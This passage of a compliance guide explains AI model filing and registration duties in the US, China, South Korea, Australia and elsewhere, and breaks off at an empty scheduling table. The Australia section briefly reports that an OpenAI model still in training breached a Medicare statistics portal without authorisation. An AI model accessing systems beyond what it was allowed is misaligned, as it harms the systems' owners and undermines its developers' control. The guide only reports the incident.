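None of these proposals is close to becoming law. In late August, a House member was still pressing for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate Republicans blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills.

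Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that many voters told pollsters AI had influenced their vote, but that it isn't yet clear what legislation will follow.

### Attempts to override state laws

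A federal statute can override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. An executive order generally can't do so on its own. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order that instead pressured the states. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened some states' federal broadband funding and called for legislation to create a single national standard.

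States kept enacting AI laws despite the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, Illinois passed its own law in 2026, and California added laws on AI evaluators and auditors in September.

In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act grew out of this broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption is narrower but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still pass laws to protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and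 enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers.

The word "new" leaves it unclear whether existing state laws would survive. The bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" the obligations it covers, which suggests that it is also meant to cover existing laws. New York's registration duty is an especially hard case because the disclosure statement covers ownership and contacts, not risk. The bill mentions registration only in its definition of outside audits and verification. If a court read that definition narrowly, a developer would have to file almost the same form with both New York and the Commerce Department.

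The pre-emption section would apply as soon as the bill became law, whereas federal registration, frameworks and audits would begin at least a year later. If the bill does override existing state laws, a large developer could spend that year with no enforceable duty under state or federal law to publish a safety framework. Congress could fix this by delaying pre-emption until the federal duties begin.

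For now, a developer can't rely on any of these proposals as a reason not to file with the states.

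## Filing a model in China

China requires a company to file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办), when it opens an AI service to the public. The CAC's provincial offices handle much of the filing work. Because the requirement applies to public services, a developer in China can train a model of any size without registering it with the CAC. Separate research ethics rules apply to the development project itself and can cover a model that is never released.

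### Three procedures that foreign accounts often merge

China has three procedures that English-language accounts often treat as one and call "registering an algorithm." A company that offers a chatbot on its own model usually has to go through two of them.

The algorithm filing is the oldest requirement. The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover services that rank, select or push content to users. The rules on deep synthesis, in force since January 2023, cover software that generates text, voices, images or virtual people. Under the deep-synthesis rules, both the companies that supply the technology and those that offer the service must file, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a guide by the law firm Han Kun (汉坤). The company files online and attaches a self-assessment written on a CAC template. The 2022 rules allow companies to file up to ten working days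 after launch, so on paper the algorithm filing isn't an advance approval.

The generative AI filing, often called the large-model filing, is much more demanding. Article 17 of the Interim Measures of 2023 mentions only a security assessment and the algorithm filing. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) describe in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* how a second track nevertheless developed for large models, with consultations and testing that take place at local CAC offices and have no explicit legal basis.

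Registration (*dengji*) is a lighter procedure for products that directly call a model someone has already filed. If a travel company adds an assistant that passes users' questions to a filed model, it only has to register the assistant. If the company fine-tunes the model first, it is arguably no longer calling the filed model directly, so it should ask the provincial office whether it needs a full filing. A product built on an unfiled foreign model doesn't qualify for registration.

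| Procedure | Who uses it | Who handles it | What officials do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Providers of recommendation or deep-synthesis services that can influence opinion; suppliers of deep-synthesis technology | CAC, through an online system | Check the form and self-assessment |
| Generative AI filing | Providers of public generative AI services | Provincial office, then national CAC | Review the documents and test the model |
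| Registration | Products that directly call a filed model | Provincial office | Keep a record, without a full review |

Confusing the algorithm filing with the generative AI filing badly distorts the statistics. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithm filings by November 2025, about 87% of them for generative AI. By the end of that year, only 748 services had completed the generative AI filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

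### Who has to file

The duty to file applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, a test the AI rules don't define. Pi and colleagues find that in practice it covers every AI service open to the Chinese public, including image generators and interfaces that outside developers can call, wherever the model was built.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the Interim Measures don't cover internal research and use. A bank can give its staff an assistant running on its own model without filing, but it must complete a filing before offering the same assistant to customers. The requirement doesn't depend on training compute, so a laboratory could train a model with 10^27 operations and not have to file anything with the CAC until it offered a service to the public.

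The filing requirement applies less clearly to publishing a model's weights. The national standard that officials use for filings defines a provider as someone who offers a generative AI service through an interactive or programmable interface, or by similar means. Posting weights for download probably isn't such a service, but a public app built on them would be.

Foreign companies can file, though the paperwork is designed for companies with a presence in China. An algorithm filing requires a business licence and the record or licence that every website in mainland China needs. Apple has filed its generative AI service, and in November 2026 it completed a filing that added tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed with 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). This suggests that a filing covers a service in particular settings and may not extend to every device a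 company sells.

### The generative AI filing in order

1. The company contacts the CAC office in the province where it is based and confirms that it needs a filing, not just a registration.
2. It assesses its own training data, model and safeguards against the national standard.
3. It submits the assessment with its user agreement, the rules it gave the people who labelled its data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
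4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. It may ask for changes and test again.
5. The national CAC completes the filing and publishes the service's name and filing number.

Officials have 30 working days to process an algorithm filing once the papers are complete, but the Interim Measures set no such limit for the generative AI filing. Advisers commonly tell applicants to allow three to six months, and a company that needs several rounds of changes could wait longer.

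The company must then show the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page. The same applies to a product that uses someone else's filed model. The CAC publishes very little else. Pi and colleagues report that it releases algorithm filings in batches as Word documents, with no searchable database, and does not publish the technical material.

A company must report changes to its filed information within 10 working days. If it closes a recommendation service, it must cancel that service's filing within 20 working days.

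### What the model has to pass

The technical requirements are in national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for filings.

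The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, promotion of terrorism, and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The others include breaches of copyright and privacy, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

The company has to write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and update them monthly. It then samples at least 1,000 questions for a test in which people check the model's answers, and at least 1,000 for a test in which software checks them. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of the 31 risks.

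Two further sets of at least 500 questions each test when the model refuses to answer. One contains questions it should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and religious or other beliefs. The second set prevents a company from passing by having its model refuse everything politically sensitive.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Result needed |
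|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

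The company must also check each data source before and after collection, and leave out any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It must keep a keyword list of at least 10,000 entries and update it weekly.

The pass mark for answers is fairly lenient. A model can give 100 risky answers to 1,000 questions and still pass, although the questions are meant to provoke such answers. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers was 89% would pass a 1,000-question test by chance about one time in six. The company also writes its own questions, so the provincial office's testing is an important check.

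The list of risks differs considerably from how the US state laws define catastrophic risk. It has no category for helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, or for a model escaping its developer's control, though questions about terrorism or illegal content might touch on the first two. A filing number is therefore evidence that a service controls its output to the public, but weak evidence about dangerous capabilities.

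The standard requires a new in-house assessment after every important update. CSET's translators doubt that China can enforce the stricter measures when companies compete so fiercely and change their models so quickly.

### How many services have filed

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing and 955 products the lighter registration, according to the CAC's notice of 20 November (国家网信办, 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*). The 2023 and 2024 filing figures come from a CAC report described by Cui (2025) in China Daily.

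| End of | Services filed | Products registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | Not available |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In the first ten months of 2026, registrations (520) overtook new filings (497). More companies now seem to be building on filed models than submitting their own services for the full review.

These totals don't measure how many advanced models China has. DeepSeek, one of its best-known developers, had only two entries among the algorithm filings in November 2025, while Tencent had 33. Local governments also pay companies to file. Shenzhen has offered up to 1 million yuan, roughly $140,000, for each registered algorithm.

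The notice records only one change to an existing filing in September and October, although more than 1,100 services had filed before then and AI companies often update their models. Either the CAC doesn't treat most updates as changes to the filing, or many companies don't report them.

### Whether the filing is a licence

For a public chatbot, the generative AI filing is in effect a licence. A company can't lawfully open the service without it, and officials test the model first and can hold back the application until they are satisfied. Pi and colleagues reach much the same view, calling the system "pre-market approval", but they apply the phrase to all three procedures. The phrase doesn't fit registration well, because officials carry out no full review, or algorithm filing, because the 2022 rules let a company file after launch.

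The filing is arguably not a licence in the formal sense, because China's Administrative Licensing Law doesn't let ministries create new licences through their own rules, and the Interim Measures are rules of that kind. This weakens the applicant's position. An authority normally has 20 working days to decide on a formal licence, and if it refuses, it must give written reasons and tell the applicant how to challenge the decision. A company whose generative AI filing stalls may have no refusal to challenge.

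Even if the CAC never accepts a filing, the developer can still train the model, use it internally and offer it abroad.

### Penalties and removals

A company that doesn't file is more likely to lose access to its market than to pay a large fine. Under the 2022 rules, the usual fine for a missing algorithm filing is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and it applies only if the company ignores an order to correct the problem or the case is serious. The Interim Measures let officials suspend a service.

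Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, warns that the CAC may take down unfiled public services in enforcement sweeps, especially those with many users or illegal content. App stores must check compliance before listing a service, and Pi and colleagues report that some have already removed noncompliant apps. If a company reaches its customers through phones, an app store's refusal could block its service as effectively as an official order.

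In July 2026, the CAC announced that the first stage of a campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree (植德). The campaign covered abuses in general, so the figure doesn't show how many products lacked a filing. Chambers also reports that the founder of a companion app, Alien Chat, faces criminal prosecution for pornographic content the app generated, not for failing to file.

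### Ethics review of the research project

A model kept in a laboratory may still need an ethics review. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that ten government departments issued trial measures on AI in April 2026. The measures took effect at once and apply to AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks, for example to human dignity, public order or health. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes a full translation.

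A company that does such work must set up an ethics committee. The head of the project submits a plan covering the algorithm, the data sources, the tests and the expected uses, along with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. A company without a suitable committee can use an outside service center.

Government-appointed experts must also review three kinds of project:

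- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behavior, emotions or health
- models, apps and systems that can influence public opinion, mobilise people or shape social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks.

The experts have another 30 days, so reviewing a project on the list could take two months even without extensions. The committee must then review it again at least every six months, compared with every 12 months for other projects.

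A general-purpose chatbot model probably belongs on the list, because officials read the similar wording in the filing rules broadly. Article 26 of the measures says expert review "may no longer be required" where a filing or registration already checks compliance with ethical requirements. That exemption helps a company planning to launch a public service, but a company developing the same model purely for research has no filing to rely on and could therefore need an expert review. Timing is also a problem for a commercial developer, because the ethics review comes at the start of a project and the filing comes near the end. The developer should get the provincial authority's view in writing before relying on the exemption.

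The general ethics rules of 2023, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), require companies to register their ethics committees and listed projects on a national platform for science and technology ethics. A company has 30 days after setting up a committee to enter its members, charter and working rules, and 30 days after a listed project is approved to enter the project plan and review results. Annual reports on both are due by 31 March. Article 26 waives only the expert review, so an exempt project probably still has to be registered.

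Geopolitechs also writes that companies must now submit proof of ethics review with their algorithm filings. None of the 37 articles it translates contains that requirement, though a provincial office could ask for the proof. Practice is still developing. In May, the industry ministry launched a pilot program in selected regions, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

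### New rules in 2026 and the missing AI law

The most specific new duties concern AI companions. Measures on services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally took effect on 15 July 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, providers must assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and step in when users show signs of addiction. Chambers reports that a companion service must undergo a CAC security assessment once it reaches certain thresholds, such as one million registered users. Its provider therefore has to track user numbers as well as complete the filing.

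No Chinese rule in force appears to set heavier duties for models because they are among the most capable. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, directs the state to strengthen the monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but that provision doesn't require developers to file anything. According to *Boiling the Frog* (2026), the government has also issued policy opinions on AI agents and plans a mandatory security standard for them. Unlike GB/T 45654, that standard would be binding in its own right.

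A general AI law has been in the government's legislative plan since 2023, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) confirms that China had not enacted one by October 2026. The state planning agency said in July that it would speed up work on the law. The law could give the generative AI filing a firmer legal basis, with deadlines for officials and a right to challenge a refusal.

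## Meeting the rules of South Korea and other governments

South Korea appears to be the only country outside the EU and the United States with a law in force that sets rules for AI based on training compute. Its threshold, 10^26 operations, is almost identical to the one in New York, California and Illinois. A developer that meets the conditions sends the results of its own risk management to the Ministry of Science and ICT, but South Korea has no register of developers.

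### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the safety duties in Article 32 apply only to AI that meets three conditions:

- its training used at least 10^26 operations in total
- it applies cutting-edge technology
- it is likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights.

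The second and third conditions are matters of judgement, so a model above the compute threshold isn't automatically covered. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 2028, when the leading models use fifty times as much. The developer could argue that the model is no longer cutting-edge. In the EU, a provider making that argument has to notify the Commission first and then carries the burden of proof. In South Korea, being cutting-edge is part of the definition of a covered model, so the developer could decide for itself that it has nothing to submit, though the ministry might disagree.

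In September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that no model in the world yet met the compute standard, though the government expected some to meet it soon. Epoch AI's outside estimates already placed two models above it, and Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests there are probably more than twenty now.

A covered developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's lifecycle, set up a system for managing safety incidents, and submit the results to the minister. The timing is less clear because the Act leaves the details to a ministerial notice. That notice was still a draft on 24 August, when BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, commented on it. Until the ministry issues a final notice, the safest course is to have the results ready when the model launches in South Korea.

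The Act defines an AI developer as someone who "develops and provides" AI. Article 32 therefore probably does not cover a model that is still in training or that a company uses only in its own laboratory. In New York, by contrast, a company becomes a frontier developer when training begins.

### What the draft notice would add

The draft notice would extend the duties to a company that turns someone else's AI into covered AI through a "substantial modification". It counts all training-related computation, including fine-tuning and data preparation, but lets a company leave out computation that made no "substantial contribution" to the AI's capabilities. The notice does not define either phrase.

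Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and a Korean company fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.01 × 10^26. If the fine-tuning counts as substantial, the Korean company takes on every Article 32 duty, although it used only 2% of the compute, and the laboratory has none. The same company would have no duties in New York, where only a developer's own compute seems to count, or in the EU, where duties would apply only if it used more than a third of the original compute.

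BSA objects that such a company can't assess risks from the original training because it has no access to the training data, the architecture or the test results. BSA wants the company to be responsible only for the risks its own changes create. The objection is fair, but its proposal would leave nobody with a duty under Article 32 to assess the original model. Requiring the laboratory to share its test results would address both problems.

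The draft doesn't specify whether the duties apply to models or to the systems built on them. Hundreds of apps can run on one model, so this could determine whether a developer submits one set of results or many. BSA argues that the duties should apply to models, which makes sense because the threshold measures training.

The draft would also require companies to report incidents in three stages: a first report within 24 hours of learning of an incident, a second within seven days of the first on the initial response, and a final one within 15 days on the cause, the harm and how the company will prevent a recurrence. An incident would include any malfunction that infringes someone's life, body or fundamental rights. Since the Korean constitution protects privacy, honour and property, a chatbot that invents a criminal record for a real person might qualify. BSA warns that companies might respond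 by assessing fewer risks, to have fewer incidents to report. It asks for a short list of serious harms and longer deadlines.

These rules could still change. In March 2026, the ministry set up a working group to review the Act. BSA, a trade group that takes part, expects the review to consider whether compute is still the right test and who should bear the duties. BSA wants the notice delayed until the review ends.

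### Foreign companies, fines and the grace period

A foreign company with no address or place of business in South Korea may have to appoint a representative there. The duty applies if the company passes any one of three tests, which International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* gives in dollars:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year
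- an average of at least one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the previous year.

The requirement to appoint a representative can also apply after the ministry has fined a company for ignoring an order to correct or stop a violation. It doesn't depend on training compute, so many more companies will need a representative than will have Article 32 results to submit. The representative submits those results for companies that have them and deals with the ministry on "high-impact" AI, the Act's category for sensitive uses.

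| Company | Article 32 results | Representative | Notice to users that the service uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratory with $2 billion in revenue, no Korean office, and a public chatbot on a model trained with 1.06 × 10^26 operations | Yes, if the other two conditions are met | Yes | Yes |
| US start-up with $3 million in revenue, no Korean office, and a chatbot on an 8-billion-parameter model with 1.2 million Korean users a day | No | Yes | Yes |
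| Korean manufacturer using its own model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, only in-house | Probably not | No | No |

South Korea can fine a developer at most 30 million won, about $20,000, for not appointing a representative. In New York, a developer would owe about the same amount after 20 days without a disclosure statement. A company that failed to submit its Article 32 results to South Korea would normally receive a corrective order first, and would risk a fine of the same size only if it ignored the order.

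Even those fines are unlikely for now. The duties have applied since January 2026, but the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate or fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as those involving loss of life or human rights violations. The grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027, about seven weeks from now, though the ministry could extend it.

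Developers should also check which version of the Act they are reading. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists an amendment promulgated on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect. English translations from 2025 don't include it, though Articles 32 (safety) and 36 (representatives) keep their numbers.

### Australia's plan

Australia has no duties in force for model developers. The government abandoned a proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI after two and a half years of consultation and expert advice, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. But *Australian AI Update*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, reports that in July 2026 the government announced mandatory AI Standards and an Office of AI, with legislation expected in early 2027.

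The plan of 10 November, which followed an OpenAI model's breach of a Medicare statistics portal, would add duties for frontier AI companies to that legislation. EconoTimes lists six:

1. Keep security controls in place during both development and deployment.
2. Take responsibility for managing serious risks from the company's models.
3. Allow independent evaluations.
4. Report incidents quickly.
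5. Publish a safety and security framework.
6. Comply with standards as the government updates them.

A developer that complies with California's law already has a framework it can adapt for the fifth duty. The third duty goes further than anything now in force in California, where a large developer has to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part but doesn't have to involve any. The sixth duty could matter most in the long run, since it would let the government tighten the rules without further agreement from developers.

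A new Australian regulator would enforce the duties and could impose "significant" penalties. It would work with Australia's AI Safety Institute, which would provide technical expertise, according to White in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

Companies would report incidents to this regulator, but the government hasn't defined an incident or set a deadline. The best indication of what it might require comes from a separate review of the Medicare breach. The government has accepted the review's 18 recommendations, one of which is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including unauthorised access to other people's systems. Such a rule would cover the Medicare case, which the American definitions probably miss, but the government has agreed only to consider adopting it.

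The biggest gap is the definition of a frontier AI company. The government describes these companies as developers of "the most technologically advanced models" and gives no threshold for compute, revenue or users. OpenAI and Anthropic can safely assume they are covered, but a company whose model is a year behind theirs can't tell whether it is. The government also hasn't said whether the duties would apply to a model that is still being trained abroad and that no Australian can use, though the OpenAI prototype that entered the Medicare portal was still in training.

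The Australian government is also considering a new criminal offence for AI companies that fail to take reasonable precautions against their models causing harm. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* (2026) says it would be the first of its kind in the world. The offence would matter far more to managers than a filing duty, but it is further from becoming law than the six duties.

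A developer has nothing to file in Australia yet, but it could usefully take part in the promised consultation, particularly on the definition and the reporting deadline.

### Vietnam, Brazil, Canada and India

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026. It classifies systems by risk, and a provider must notify the science ministry of the classification before putting a medium-risk or high-risk system into use. The law has no compute test, but it can still apply to a model developer because medium risk includes systems that could mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. A public chatbot may well fit that description. Systems already operating when the law took effect generally have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance.

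In Brazil, the Senate passed Bill 2338 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's version would impose duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, including testing and documenting the risks before release. The bill will not be binding until both chambers agree on it and the president signs it. Deputies can rewrite these provisions, so a developer should check the Chamber's text before preparing to comply.

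Canada came close to imposing a similar duty. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, originally covered "high-impact" systems. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments that would have required developers of general-purpose systems to assess and reduce risks before release. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The United Kingdom's government said in July 2024 that it would seek requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill by the end of 2025.

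India briefly went much further, asking platforms to get what this report calls a licence. On 1 March 2024, its electronics and IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get explicit government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to users in India. But the advisory didn't specify how much testing was enough, how to apply, or how long an answer would take. A minister soon said that it was meant for large platforms and not for start-ups, though the text contained no such exemption. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked platforms to label such models as possibly unreliable.

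The Indian advisory lasted two weeks, and its legal force was doubtful because a ministry can't normally impose a licensing requirement by sending companies a letter. Old compliance guides still sometimes list the permission requirement, which developers should treat as withdrawn.

### Voluntary reporting under the Hiroshima Process

In 2023, the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima Process. Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, has run a reporting framework based on the code. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they assess risks, secure their models and govern their work, and the OECD publishes the answers without verifying them. The first 20 participants included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Japanese companies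 such as NEC and Fujitsu. Unlike registration, the framework has no threshold above which companies must take part and no penalty for staying out. Taking part doesn't satisfy any of the filing duties in South Korea, the EU or the American states, though a developer can reuse much of the material. Japan, which started the process, passed an AI law in 2025 that contains no filing duty for models and no fines.

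### Where the law covers systems but not models

Many governments regulate only the uses of AI, but South Korea also regulates the underlying models. Its high-impact category covers uses such as recruitment and loan screening, and CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, also lists the assessment of school pupils. These uses are covered regardless of the model's size.

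A developer should first work out who provides the system. If the developer sells its own recruitment app in Seoul, it must check whether the app is high-impact, manage the risks, have people supervise the app, and keep the records for five years. If a Korean bank builds a loan-screening tool on the developer's model, the bank has those duties. The developer is still affected in practice, because the bank must prepare an explanation of how the AI reaches its results and can't do that well without information only the developer has.

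The developer can prepare for this by giving business customers standard documents on the model's training data, test results and known weaknesses. Its contracts should state which sensitive uses it supports in each country and require customers to notify the developer before starting one of those uses. If the developer doesn't want its model used for loan decisions, it should prohibit that use in the contract and act when it learns of a breach.

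Classifications can change after a contract is signed. In September 2026, the Korean government was revising its guidelines on what counts as high-impact, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026). A company that is unsure of its classification can ask the science ministry for a ruling. This normally takes 30 days but can take 60, so the company should apply at least two months before launch.

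General laws can also affect AI developers. According to the Attorney-General's Department, Australia's July 2026 priorities include a "digital duty of care" that would require AI companies to design their products for safety, and changes to privacy and consumer law. A small developer not covered by the frontier duties could be subject to all of these if it offers a single consumer app.

In countries with no detailed rules, developers can follow the OECD's due diligence guidance for companies that develop or use AI. It maps each step to provisions of existing risk management frameworks, so a developer can see which steps its current work already covers. The guidance says its practical examples are not a complete checklist and won't all suit every company.

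## Placing the filings in the project schedule

A model's filings are due at different points in its development, some of them months before release, so a developer that leaves them all to the launch checklist will miss the earliest ones. The table matches the duties to project gates for a large frontier developer that offers its model in all the places listed and has signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

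| Project gate | What falls due | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the compute budget | Notification within two weeks, if the plan exceeds 10^25 operations | EU |
| | Ethics review, if the research takes place there | China |
| Start of pre-training | Disclosure statement already on file, if the intended total exceeds 10^26 | New York, Illinois |
| | Safety framework already published, on the same condition | New York, California |
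| Start of post-training | New compute estimate, and any filing above that it sets off | EU and the three states |
| First extensive internal use | Risk review under the safety framework; summaries every three months | New York, California |
| Release | Transparency report | New York, California |
| | Report on the model; technical documentation; summary of training data | EU |
| | Completed filing for a public service | China |
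| | Results of risk management, if the model is covered | South Korea |
| Substantial modification | New transparency report | New York, California |
| | Updated report on the model | EU |

The start of extensive internal use is hard to date because New York's Act doesn't define "extensively". The developer should define the term in its safety framework, for example as use by more than 200 employees or any access to live company systems.

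A model's release date can be earlier than its public launch. Suppose the public launch is on 15 September, but a bank starts paying to use a preview version in its call centre on 25 August. That counts as deployment under New York law, so the transparency report is due that day. If the bank is in the EU, the European release date is probably 25 August too.

The rules on modification also differ. A company that has signed the Code must update its model report when the model's abilities change materially, even if the cause is new tools or more computation per answer. Suppose a developer lets a released model operate a computer, without training it further. The developer must finish the European update before customers get the feature. In New York and California, it needs a new transparency report only if the change makes the model "substantially modified" under the developer's own framework.

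### Why the duties start at different times

The EU's duty depends on what a provider can foresee, and New York's depends on what the provider intends once training has begun. Transparency reports are not due until release. For one model, these dates can be seven months apart.

A company can foresee passing a threshold without intending to. Suppose its plan stops just below the threshold but includes an option to train for ten more days if the results are good. If the company thinks it will probably use the option, it meets the European test, but it arguably doesn't meet New York's until it decides to do so. That decision could come in the middle of a training run, and New York allows no time to file afterwards, so a company with such an option should prepare its disclosure statement before training starts.

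At least some of a company's duties under the New York Act probably begin before its training compute passes 10^26 operations, because the New York State Legislature's text defines a frontier developer to include a company that has only "initiated the training". A company could argue that it has no duties until it passes that threshold, because the Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. But on that reading, the words "initiated the training" would have little effect.

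The registration deadline depends on when the Act first covers a company. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the governor's announcement that large frontier developers must register "by January 1, 2027", which is right for companies the Act already covers. A company that starts its first frontier model in March 2027 has until training begins, because it must file the statement before development. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* reads the Act the same way. Bot Mutiny notes that the registration portal is behind a login, so the company should set up its account well before training begins.

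In its guide to California's SB 53, the law firm Nelson Mullins recommends building the transparency report into the company's release workflow and deployment checklist. This is sensible because the report is due at release, but a European notification on the same checklist would be months late.

### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The AI Act sets few dates between notification and release. The Code's safety and security chapter adds more for companies that sign it.

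| What the company does | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Confirms its safety framework | Four weeks after notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release |
| Gives the AI Office the unredacted framework, or an update | Five business days after confirming it |
| Gives the AI Office its report on the model (the Model Report) | By the day of release |
| Gives the AI Office an updated Model Report | Five business days after confirming the update |

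A framework is "confirmed" when it has received every approval the company's own governance procedures require. If those procedures require a board vote and the board meets only once a quarter, the company could miss the four-week deadline even though the document is finished.

A company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model, whichever date is earlier. The two-week limit comes first when the company releases the model less than six weeks after notifying the Commission. For example, if it notifies on 1 September and releases on 22 September, it must confirm the framework by 8 September, although the four-week limit would fall on 29 September.

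The four weeks start on the day the company notifies, even if that is before the notification deadline, so a company that notifies promptly has to finish its framework sooner. This mainly affects a company's first notified model, because one framework can cover later models as long as the company keeps it up to date.

The company can deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and whether the model materially changes the wider risk picture. The company can't use the extra time to put off deciding whether the model is safe enough, because it must complete a full risk assessment before release.

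The framework must also name trigger points for lighter tests during development. A company can define them by measures such as time, training compute, stage of development or number of users. In the worked example below, testing every 2 × 10^25 operations would mean one test during 90 days of pre-training and four during 70 days of post-training. Monthly tests would be spread evenly, so fewer would fall in post-training, when reinforcement learning may be adding abilities quickly.

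The Code also requires forecasts. For each major risk, the company defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It then estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. Suppose a company uses four tiers for cyberattacks and its most capable model is in tier 2. It might forecast a 20% chance of having a tier 3 model by the end of 2027 and a 60% chance by the end of 2028. It can give a range of dates instead and draw on forecasts it has made with other providers, but it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

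The forecast should agree with the training plan. If the company has budgeted for a run ten times larger next spring but doesn't expect a tier 3 model until 2031, it should be able to explain why. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets no standard for how accurate forecasts must be, and companies have some reason to predict late dates, because early ones lead to questions. The AI Office can still compare successive forecasts with what happened, since each new version of the framework comes with a list of changes and the reasons for them.

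These deadlines don't bind providers that haven't signed the Code, but those providers still have to show how they meet the Act's duties. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. These providers may still find it easiest to adopt similar dates.

### A worked calendar

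Suppose a company in New York had $600 million in revenue in 2026 and has never trained a frontier model. It has signed the Code and plans to release its new model in the United States and the EU on 15 September 2027.

On 1 February, its managers approve pre-training at 4 × 10^23 operations a day for 90 days, a total of 3.6 × 10^25. They leave the post-training budget for later and expect it to be small, as it was for earlier models. On 17 May, encouraged by early results, they approve 70 days of post-training at 10^24 operations a day, which raises the total to 1.06 × 10^26. The job titles in the table are examples.

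| Date in 2027 | What happens | Filing or document | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
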